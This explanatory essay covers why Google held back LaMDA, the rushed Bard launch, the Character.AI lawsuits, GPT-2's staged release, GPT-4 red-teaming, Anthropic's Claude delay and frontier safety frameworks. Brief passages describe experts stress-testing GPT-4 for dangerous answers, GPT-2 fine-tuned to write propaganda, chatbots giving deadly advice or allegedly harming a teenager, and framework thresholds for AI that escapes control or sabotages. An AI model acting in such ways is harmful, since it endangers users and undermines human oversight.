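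Unnamed current and former employees gave the closest thing to inside testimony about revenue. They told Fox Business that years of controversy over AI had made executives wary that a public demonstration could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising business. The two motives overlap, since people who stopped trusting Google would also use its search engine less.

In December 2022, Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had believed LaMDA was sentient, told TheWrap that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". Two months later Google announced Bard, which it based partly on LaMDA. Lemoine's prediction deserves more weight than most explanations given after the event.

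### The government's theory of delay

The Department of Justice and a group of states accused Google of illegally protecting its search monopoly. Google paid billions of dollars a year, including $26 billion in 2021, to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. The government argued that these contracts kept competitors such as Microsoft's Bing from getting enough users to improve.

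Chatbots came into the case because the government had to show that consumers had suffered. Its theory, as Alba and Nylen describe it, was that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and held it back for fear of losing its monopoly. The government's main evidence was how fast Google moved once Microsoft began competing in generative AI. A similar argument about delayed innovation had helped break up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s.

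A weaker version of the theory could be true even if no one at Google feared chatbots. Michael Whinston, the government's economic expert, testified that the contracts reduced Google's incentive to improve its products. Google had little fear of losing users if it failed to improve, and weak competition reduced that fear further. "Google is going to run faster if it has more competition," he said. On this account, Google's leaders could have been sincerely concerned about toxicity and still taken their time, because the company lost almost nothing by waiting.

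The U.S. Department of Justice supported this with an episode from 2009, when Microsoft launched Bing. Google's engineers worked under a "Precision Code Orange", an internal emergency, to improve their results. A strategy presentation said that many search quality innovations were waiting, and included the instruction "Get them out." Six months later, Google's board received a report stating that search quality was improving significantly faster and that competition was good for Google. Similarly, after regulators in Europe required Google to let phone users choose their search engine, the company started a program called "Go Big in Europe", assigning additional full-time engineers and spending millions of dollars on features such as better sports results.

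These examples show a pattern of Google holding back useful improvements until a competitor appeared, and nobody has suggested that it delayed better sports results because of toxicity. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which carried real risks. The filing is also selective, because it was written by lawyers who chose documents that would help them win the case.

Some of the same documents show that executives argued over money. In 2018 Raghavan warned a finance executive that engineers wanted to quit because they thought Google paid "lip service" to users while squeezing out revenue. The next year Ben Gomes, then head of search, complained that search was "getting too close to the money". Both men were resisting the pressure for revenue, and they were discussing search and advertising rather than chatbots. Still, their complaints make it likely that revenue played some part in decisions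 about a product that could have changed how people search.

To prove that Google had a monopoly in search, the government argued that generative AI systems were not a reasonable substitute for a search engine. If so, it is less obvious why Google should have feared LaMDA. That fear is compatible with the government's argument if the danger was a chatbot inside a competing search engine rather than a chatbot by itself, and Google did react to that danger in February 2023. But before Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, Google was the only large search company with a chatbot like LaMDA, and it could have added LaMDA to its own search engine on its own terms.

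Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search at Google, told Fox Business that the company had been demonstrating search products with generative AI internally since early 2022, many months before ChatGPT. This counts against the idea that Google had simply buried the technology, but it doesn't show that Google would have released those products soon.

At a hearing before the trial, the government's lead lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, suggested that ChatGPT and similar products might have appeared earlier if Google had not monopolized search, but said this was impossible to know, PYMNTS reported.

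### What the court found about Bard

At the trial, the government's lawyer David Dahlquist suggested that Google had rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. Reid denied this but admitted that Bard had given a wrong answer at its unveiling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). She said that Microsoft's presentation had also contained errors, and that such errors were why Google had hesitated.

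The dates made her denial hard to accept. Search Engine Land, whose editor openly scorned the denial, noted that Microsoft had invited one of the site's journalists on February 2 to a briefing on February 7. Google announced Bard on February 6.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled on August 5, 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He found that Google had accelerated Bard's public pilot and launched it one day before Microsoft's announcement (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2024, finding of fact 112). This is the most authoritative statement on the matter because Mehta had heard both sides and had no stake in Google's reputation.

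The finding establishes that without competition from Microsoft, Google would have launched Bard later. Google therefore didn't release Bard simply because the chatbot had reached the company's usual standard. Google more or less conceded this when it told Fox Business that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, given all the excitement, it had wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

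The court's finding that Google accelerated doesn't explain why it had held back in the years before. A company concerned about users could have sped up because the public now had a chatbot anyway. One worried about its reputation could have done so because looking slow had become more embarrassing than looking careless, and one protecting its advertising because Bing was about to compete for its searches. The court did not have to choose between these motives, since its ruling against Google rested on the contracts that made Google the default search engine. Google also didn't drop all caution when it accelerated, since only trusted testers could use Bard at first.

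### Can the motives be separated?

Google's caution went beyond protecting its search business. Its image generator, Imagen, posed little threat to search advertising, yet Google withheld it because of stereotypes and fake photographs. The same is true of several products that Nemade's team imagined for its chatbot, such as video game characters with complex personalities. Imagen doesn't show whether the company was more worried about harm or about bad publicity, since a biased image generator would have caused both.

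The chatbots' known faults remained in February 2023, but when Microsoft challenged Google, its leaders decided to accept them. Their concern for users and high standards may well have been sincere, but it did not keep Google waiting once delay became a commercial risk. The record fits a fairly ordinary explanation: Google's leaders worried about errors and offensive replies, partly for users' sake and partly for the company's reputation, and its dominance in search let them act on those worries with little commercial risk. There is no good evidence that Google deliberately planned to suppress chatbots to protect its advertising.

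A mixed motive doesn't make the restraint worthless. Restaurants keep their kitchens clean partly because they fear bad reviews, and their customers are no less safe for it. If keeping LaMDA internal spared people abuse or bad medical advice, it did so regardless of Pichai's motives. Self-interest can even be more dependable than good intentions, as long as both lead to the same action.

But a steward looks after something for other people, and the word suggests that those people's interests will still count when they conflict with the steward's own. Google's conduct before November 2022 can't show this, because waiting mostly served both its interests and the public's. When those interests diverged, Google moved its launch forward. Hinton's praise for Google's caution therefore fairly describes what the company did, but it was a poor guide to what the company would do next.

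## What happened once Google and its former researchers released chatbots?

In November 2022, about four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, defended the company's caution to the Associated Press. He said Google did not yet want people producing material in bulk "without any controls", and that it would be irresponsible for Google to drive this. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) reported the remarks on February 1, five days before Google announced Bard.

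### From code red to a public chatbot

By December 2022, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and decided to take more risks. Bloomberg described the change the following April, using internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal republished the report as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Employees said the leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

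Google also sped up its reviews. The New York Times saw a company presentation about a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve new technology more quickly. Development teams would do some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

On February 6, 2023, Pichai announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA. Only trusted testers could use it at first, but Google planned to open it to the public "in the coming weeks", as Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*. The court in the search case later found that Google had accelerated this pilot.

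Pichai's announcement suggested that Bard could explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a child. In Google's own demonstration, which used an example the company had picked, Bard wrongly credited the telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet's $100 billion fall in market value followed this error. A quick search would have caught the mistake, so part of the failure was a lack of ordinary checking.

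Employees complained at a staff meeting on March 2. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that one called the demonstration "demoralizing" and another wrote that the launch seemed "like a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, saying Google had worked on AI for a long time. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, said that Bard "has not launched" and that Google was still testing it. Google opened Bard to the public later that month.

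### The warnings about Bard

Shortly before the public launch, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February, an employee had posted the message "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which nearly 7,000 people viewed. Bloomberg's report does not describe anyone harmed by following Bard's advice, and a few alarming answers don't show how often ordinary users would have received one. But Pichai and Dean had cited the risk of such plausible, badly wrong answers in December as a reason for moving slowly.

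Google also relaxed the scores a product needed before release. Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles, told its members in December that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

In March, members of Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In her statement, she did not deny that the reviewers had advised against launching, so the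 two accounts differ mainly over who set that advice aside.

An anonymous former employee gave a harsher account in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. The source said that some employees wanted to examine the data behind Bard because early results were "concerning", but that managers refused because Google was losing to ChatGPT. This evidence is thin because it rests on one unnamed person. Gennai's own defence, which is more revealing, was that her decision was sound because Bard was a preview and such review steps were not typical for demos.

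In 2021, Google's executive council decided that the company should not launch any large language model without a full review. If a preview open to anyone who signed up did not count as a launch, that rule gave the public little protection. The word "experiment" may therefore have lowered the standard of review as well as the public's expectations.

Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its principles. But in January it had laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programs. Employees said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products. Two employees said most ethics reviews of products were voluntary, apart from those at Google Cloud and those on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

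Some Google employees, however, believed that the company had done enough safety checks before the launch and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Nemade, the chatbot's former product manager, saw "some positive changes" from the code red. Google's earlier caution had also hindered its own engineers. Another former employee said that engineers had often found it so hard to get access to the company's best models that they tried out ideas on other companies' models first.

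The reviewers had identified the danger before the public encountered it, but they could only advise. Google's leaders made the decision, as they had when they declined to release Meena, and this time they were afraid of falling behind.

### Fewer research papers

Google had long been open about its research, even when it kept its models private. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Axios (2025) that it had published "almost all of our innovations", including the transformer. "Clearly that makes progress go faster," he said.

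Google became more restrictive about publishing its research after ChatGPT's release. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told researchers in February to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

Concern for safety could justify delaying a paper that taught people how to misuse a model. It doesn't explain a rule that products must come first, which protects Google's lead whatever the paper is about. Google had good commercial reasons for the change, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer. But outside scientists use published research to find a technology's weaknesses, and they can't do so while a company holds back its papers to stay ahead.

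Researchers who studied such weaknesses at Google sometimes met resistance there. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, who left in February 2023, had co-written a paper arguing that large models could not be both robust and private. He told Bloomberg that Google questioned his involvement under the company's name, so he published under his academic affiliation instead.

Google has also been slow to publish safety information. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's name for a system card. When the magazine asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, Google did not answer. At a summit in Seoul, Google had promised to be open about its safety evaluations, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Outsiders could at first use Gemini 2.5 Pro but not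 read its safety results, the reverse of the situation with LaMDA.

### Character.AI

Google kept its chatbot private, but that didn't stop its inventors, De Freitas and Shazeer, from building another at Character.AI. Their service let people talk with "Characters", companion chatbots mostly made by other users. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, though it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

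In 2024, Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's technology and rehire Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of their colleagues. Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

Weeks after the deal, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide because of long, deeply intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. The parties settled, but other families brought similar lawsuits, and American states and foreign regulators opened investigations.

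Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

On December 2, Character.ai announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the brand, apps and AI models, and intends to keep the service running. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The sale is not yet final. State regulators oppose the deal, which covers 21 million user accounts,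 ahead of a December court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The case is a good reason for developers to be careful with companion chatbots, especially for children. Google's tests of LaMDA would probably have missed the harm Garcia described, because crowd workers mostly checked individual replies against a list of rules, while her lawsuit was about the effect of a long relationship. A chatbot can do well on such a test and still be bad for a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. A companion chatbot's appeal also depends on people's tendency to treat humanlike systems as human, so a developer should study long-term use before offering one to minors.

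But we can't tell from Character.AI what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA. No court decided whether the chatbots caused the death of Garcia's son, because the parties settled. Character.AI also made choices that Google might not have made, such as letting users create companions and admitting teenagers. Google's public test of LaMDA in 2022 was far more restricted, but the company's engineers had wanted to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, where even a very rare harm could have affected many people.

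Bard is a closer comparison because it came from Google and ran on LaMDA. The warnings about it mostly concerned false or dangerous answers, not emotional dependence. This suggests that a chatbot's harms depend heavily on what its developer invites people to use it for.

Character.AI also complicates the case for Google's restraint. Had Google released LaMDA in some form, De Freitas and Shazeer might have stayed, and their work would have remained under Google's reviews. Instead they left for a start-up with far less to lose. Google isn't responsible for everything its former employees built, but its refusal to release LaMDA probably prevented less harm than it seemed to at the time.

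### Hassabis's case for the laboratory

Hassabis thinks the whole industry should have waited longer. In August 2025, he told the Guardian that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab and researchers would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". AlphaFold, for which he shared a Nobel Prize, is a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He stood by this view in an April 2026 interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, which Versolexis transcribed.

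DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis had already urged caution in January 2023, telling Time, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (*DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, 2023). Google announced Bard less than four weeks later. Hassabis later told Axios (2024) that he would rather AI had "stayed more of a scientific level".

In the 2026 interview, he said his ideal was an effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. The best scientists would have made sure they understood each step towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human mind can). This might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, people would have benefited from narrow systems, each built for one purpose.

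AlphaFold is a slightly odd argument for keeping AI in the laboratory, because releasing its predictions made it so useful. DeepMind had considered a service that would predict a protein's shape on request. During a meeting, Hassabis worked out that DeepMind could instead predict the shapes of all 200 million known proteins within about a year, and DeepMind put the results online for free. He says more than 3 million scientists have used AlphaFold. His example therefore supports releasing narrow tools before general ones, rather than withholding AI altogether. A protein database carries some risks, but people won't form intimate relationships with it as they might with a chatbot.

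The remark about cancer is too optimistic. Hassabis himself says that a drug takes about ten years to develop and that only about 10% of candidates get through clinical trials. A few more years without public chatbots might have given drug development more staff and computing power, but would hardly have been enough to cure cancer.

According to *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025), Hassabis told the Guardian that leading laboratories had systems similar to ChatGPT but held them back because of flaws such as invented facts. He added that no one, including OpenAI, had fully understood how much people would get out of them despite those flaws. "You can be a bit too close to your own technology," he said. The delay he describes sounds more like a misjudgment about a product than a sacrifice for the public good. It was an easy misjudgment to make, as the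 novelist Robin Sloan's experience with a writing assistant based on LaMDA suggests. He told O'Brien that it was impressive at first but then disappointed him "in a thousand little ways".

Hassabis concedes that the public gained from the release of chatbots. Competition has made progress much faster, which helps the good uses of AI too. Ordinary people can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and society can get used to AI in steps instead of meeting a far more powerful system all at once. He told Abram that developers also learn from release, because a company can't fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it, however good its own testing is.

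This last gain is real, but it puts users at risk. Google's own employees had already said that Bard gave dangerous advice, so the company didn't need the public to discover it. Children were among the people who tested Character.AI's product. In the 2023 interview, Hassabis complained that the public were the guinea pigs for AI, but by 2026 he counted much the same kind of public testing among the benefits of release.

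Hassabis also runs his laboratory to compete in the current market. In the same month as the Abram interview, he said on another podcast that Google DeepMind had needed to become "scrappier" and "ship things really quickly" in a "ferocious" market, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). This doesn't necessarily make him a hypocrite, because the slow, scientific approach he wanted would have required the leading laboratories to wait together. Google had mostly waited alone, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT was enough to end its restraint.

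## What did the first staged releases show?

OpenAI, whose chatbot later ended Google's restraint, made headlines in 2019 by withholding a language model. On February 14 it announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not publish the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It published a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

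### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automatically produce abusive social media posts, according to its own report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It worried most about the larger versions because they wrote coherent text more reliably.

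It seems to have settled on a gradual release only afterwards. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its stance in May, when it published a second version and began to speak of a "staged release". Two more followed:

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score reported | A research paper |
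| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A first report and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A better detector and an updated report |

The pauses let OpenAI study each model in use before it released a larger one. They also gave other people time to prepare.

### What OpenAI did between the steps

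OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. The institutions had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send the company any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

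That is more outside scrutiny than Google allowed for Meena the following year, but OpenAI still chose the reviewers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in a staged release. Otherwise, auditors may seem afraid to share unflattering results in case they lose their access.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. They picked the three or four most readable results out of 20 for each model size. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored about 75%, much the same as the real newspaper.

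Kreps and McCain repeated the study without picking the best texts by hand, because a spammer would not read through 20 drafts. The table shows the resulting scores, which combine clarity, accuracy and believability. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

OpenAI said these results made it more inclined to release the largest model, because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the model already public. The last step added 0.19 points, whereas the step before had added 0.65. This is reasonable up to a point, but the last step looked small partly because OpenAI had already released the earlier models. A developer that compares each model only with its previous release can add a lot of risk over several releases without asking whether the total is acceptable.

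Machine-written text was difficult to detect. OpenAI's first simple detector classified 88% of texts correctly for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it catches 95 of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flags 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of its flags are false.

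The Middlebury researchers further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each copy learned to produce consistent propaganda, which showed that misuse was possible. To see whether anyone was attempting it, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate groups. It found people talking about spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written any code. This talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of it, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea.

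The monitoring mostly covered people with little skill. Governments and sophisticated criminals don't discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to them. Its finding of "minimal evidence" of misuse is reassuring about amateurs but reveals little about the groups most able to run a disinformation campaign.

### Two students catch up

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich had planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after discussions with other researchers.

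Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, went ahead with their own version that month. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted another laboratory's code, collected web pages similar to those OpenAI had used, and trained a model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it through a program for researchers. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

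The students published their model's weights more than two months before OpenAI published its own. They argued that many others could do the same, and that a model that writes fake text is also one of the best tools for detecting it. OpenAI's results partly support the second point. Detectors trained on a large model's output also worked well on text from smaller models, but those trained on smaller models' output worked less well on text from larger ones.

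Gokaslan and colleagues said they had repeatedly tried and failed to contact GPT-2's creators. OpenAI complained in its report that it had been largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. A developer that withholds a model to gain time needs this information to judge how much time it has.

### Danger or publicity?

Many academics had objected from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the day after the announcement that the reaction from specialists in language processing had been largely negative. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it for media attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, told OpenAI on Twitter that it was doing the "opposite of open". In another tweet collected by Packt Hub, Mark Riedl, who also works on AI, called the decision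 a "win-win-win" for the company. He said it had done good work, made the work look more impressive by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

The critics were right that withholding a model makes it harder for other scientists to check the work, and that the announcement brought OpenAI a lot of publicity. They were less convincing about the motive, because a company that only wanted attention had little reason to spend nine months negotiating with universities and publishing results that made its own detectors look inadequate.

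OpenAI's better reply was that GPT-2 mattered mainly as practice. By November other organisations had released larger language models, so withholding the last version no longer protected anyone much. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give developers of future powerful models a "test case" of a full staged release. It makes sense to rehearse on a model that probably isn't very dangerous, although this doesn't fit well with the alarm of the original announcement.

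The first staged release had some influence on other developers. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in steps, and Hugging Face decided not to publish some of its models. These were mostly research groups, and none had to give up a product that could have made it billions.

### From a file to an interface

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. On June 11, 2020, it announced that outsiders could use the model only through a programming interface, starting with a free two-month private trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

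OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so it could still close accounts and add filters after release, which it could not do for GPT-2's published files. Because it handled every request, it could also scan for patterns such as thousands of near-identical product reviews, and limit how much text one account produced.

OpenAI had to look for misuse of GPT-2 by reading forums and hoping that people would mention it. With GPT-3, it could examine directly how people used the model. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI promised to cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

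An interface also earns money. Looking back on the decision, OpenAI later listed paying for its research as the first reason and being able to respond to misuse as the second. The two motives led to the same action, as Google's reputation and its concern for users had, but they can conflict later. A developer loses sales when it closes an abusive customer's account or opens access slowly. An interface limits outside researchers too, since they can query the model but cannot inspect or alter its weights.

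A hosted model reaches more people, including those who want to misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues had warned of this in 2019, comparing such simple tools to an app for making fake videos. Hosting a model gives the developer much more control over misuse, but probably also leads more people to attempt it.

### GPT-4 waits while ChatGPT rushes

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, its staff and more than 50 outside experts tried to get dangerous answers from the model, and OpenAI trained it to refuse more of the requests that produced them. OpenAI described the results in a system card published with the model. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4 in February, so some users had access to the model before its official release.

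In the middle of this period, OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry. It had considered launching a chat assistant together with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to a Reuters investigation that Inside Retail republished in June 2026. In mid-November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that a competitor was working on a chatbot and told employees to get one ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled. The account comes from four unnamed people, but it suggests OpenAI could test one model patiently while rushing out a product based on another.

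### Claude and the cost of waiting

The competitor was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. It already had a chatbot, Claude, and had decided not to release it. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* places the decision in the summer of 2022, just after Anthropic finished training the model. Reuters dates the first version of Claude to early 2022. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

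Amodei worried about how other companies would react once they saw Claude, whereas OpenAI's concern in 2019 was what users would do with GPT-2. Testing a model's answers can't remove the danger of a race between companies, and a safe, impressive chatbot might start one even faster than a bad chatbot.

Anthropic gave selected safety researchers access to Claude from 2022, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo then tested Claude for several months before Anthropic offered it to businesses in March 2023, as The Star's *New ChatGPT challenger emerges with 'Claude'* (2023) reported.

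According to NDTV's summary of a podcast, Amodei said the world "probably" gained a few months and Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Perrigo put the likely cost in the billions of dollars. Anthropic later recovered much of its position by selling to businesses, and by 2026 OpenAI was shifting towards the same customers.

His estimate of a few months is plausible. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer, the race might have begun about three months earlier. But if Altman had not heard the rumours, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, about four months later than it did. If Reuters' account is right, Anthropic's delay gave the world some time, but the news that Claude existed then led OpenAI to release sooner than it might have otherwise. No competitor slowed down in response to the delay. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected he had done the right thing, but that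 "it's not totally clear-cut."

### Was the delay a costly signal?

Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and her co-authors used the case in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked how companies and governments can show that they mean what they say about AI. Anyone can promise to be careful. A costly signal, as CSET defines it, is a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. The paper distinguishes four kinds:

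- **Tying hands:** a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** costs built in from the start, such as investment in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** costs the sender will keep paying in the future.
- **Reducible costs:** costs paid at the start that the sender can later win back.

Toner and her co-authors classed Claude's delayed release as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited. They wrote that the company had shown its "willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. The comparison angered Altman. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, citing The New Yorker, reports that he confronted Toner and allegedly tried to have her removed from the board. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned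 within days and she lost her seat.

The lost revenue makes Anthropic's concern more believable, since a company that cared only about money would have had a strong reason to launch. But Anthropic recovered some of that cost, which made it partly "reducible" in the paper's terms. Many people in AI safety trusted Anthropic more because of the delay, and its reputation helped set it apart as it raised more than $7 billion from investors.

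A signal also has to reach the people it is meant to influence. OpenAI announced in 2019 that it was withholding GPT-2, and other laboratories followed its example. In November 2022, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders apparently knew of Claude only through rumours, from which they concluded that a competitor was about to launch.

The delay also didn't commit Anthropic to waiting again. When the company later loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei's 2022 decision is good evidence of what he was willing to give up then, but Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people with far less to lose.

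### Little harm and no comparison

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, but that doesn't show that the staged release prevented misuse. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still hard to make a language model produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. Skilled groups may also have misused it unnoticed.

From August 2019 anyone could download the Brown students' model, which was the same size as OpenAI's largest, yet OpenAI's monitoring had found no significant misuse by November. So OpenAI probably prevented very little harm by withholding its largest model during those last months. This is weak evidence about whether withholding it prevented harm in February, when fewer people knew how to build such a model, and even weaker evidence about withholding GPT-4 or Claude, which were far more capable.

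Nobody can observe what would have happened if Claude had gone on sale in the summer of 2022. But a developer that offers a model through an interface could measure harms to individual users better than these companies did, by admitting randomly chosen applicants first and comparing them with those still waiting. This comparison would not measure the effect on elections or on a race between companies, because those effects reach people whether or not they have an account.

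## How do large developers now decide what to release?

OpenAI and Anthropic had no written policy for deciding how long to hold back GPT-2 or the first Claude. Large developers now have written policies, called frontier safety frameworks, and California law requires them to publish these. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. In most of them, the developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection, tests new models for those abilities, and adds protection when it finds them.

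### Three frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. Google sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some of these dangers, to cover harm that would be significant but not severe.

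OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

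Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. It reaches the third if people rely on it so heavily that it could carry out serious sabotage. It reaches the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. None of the four covers cyberattacks, the danger that most worried Google and OpenAI in 2026.

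| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level", with a safety case above a critical level | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safeguards against weapons misuse, and a published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
| Before internal use | Protection of the weights, and a risk review before "high-risk" uses above certain thresholds | Safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale use of a model with High hacking ability | No public analysis in advance, but one within 30 days of finding a significantly greater risk |
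| Who decides | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
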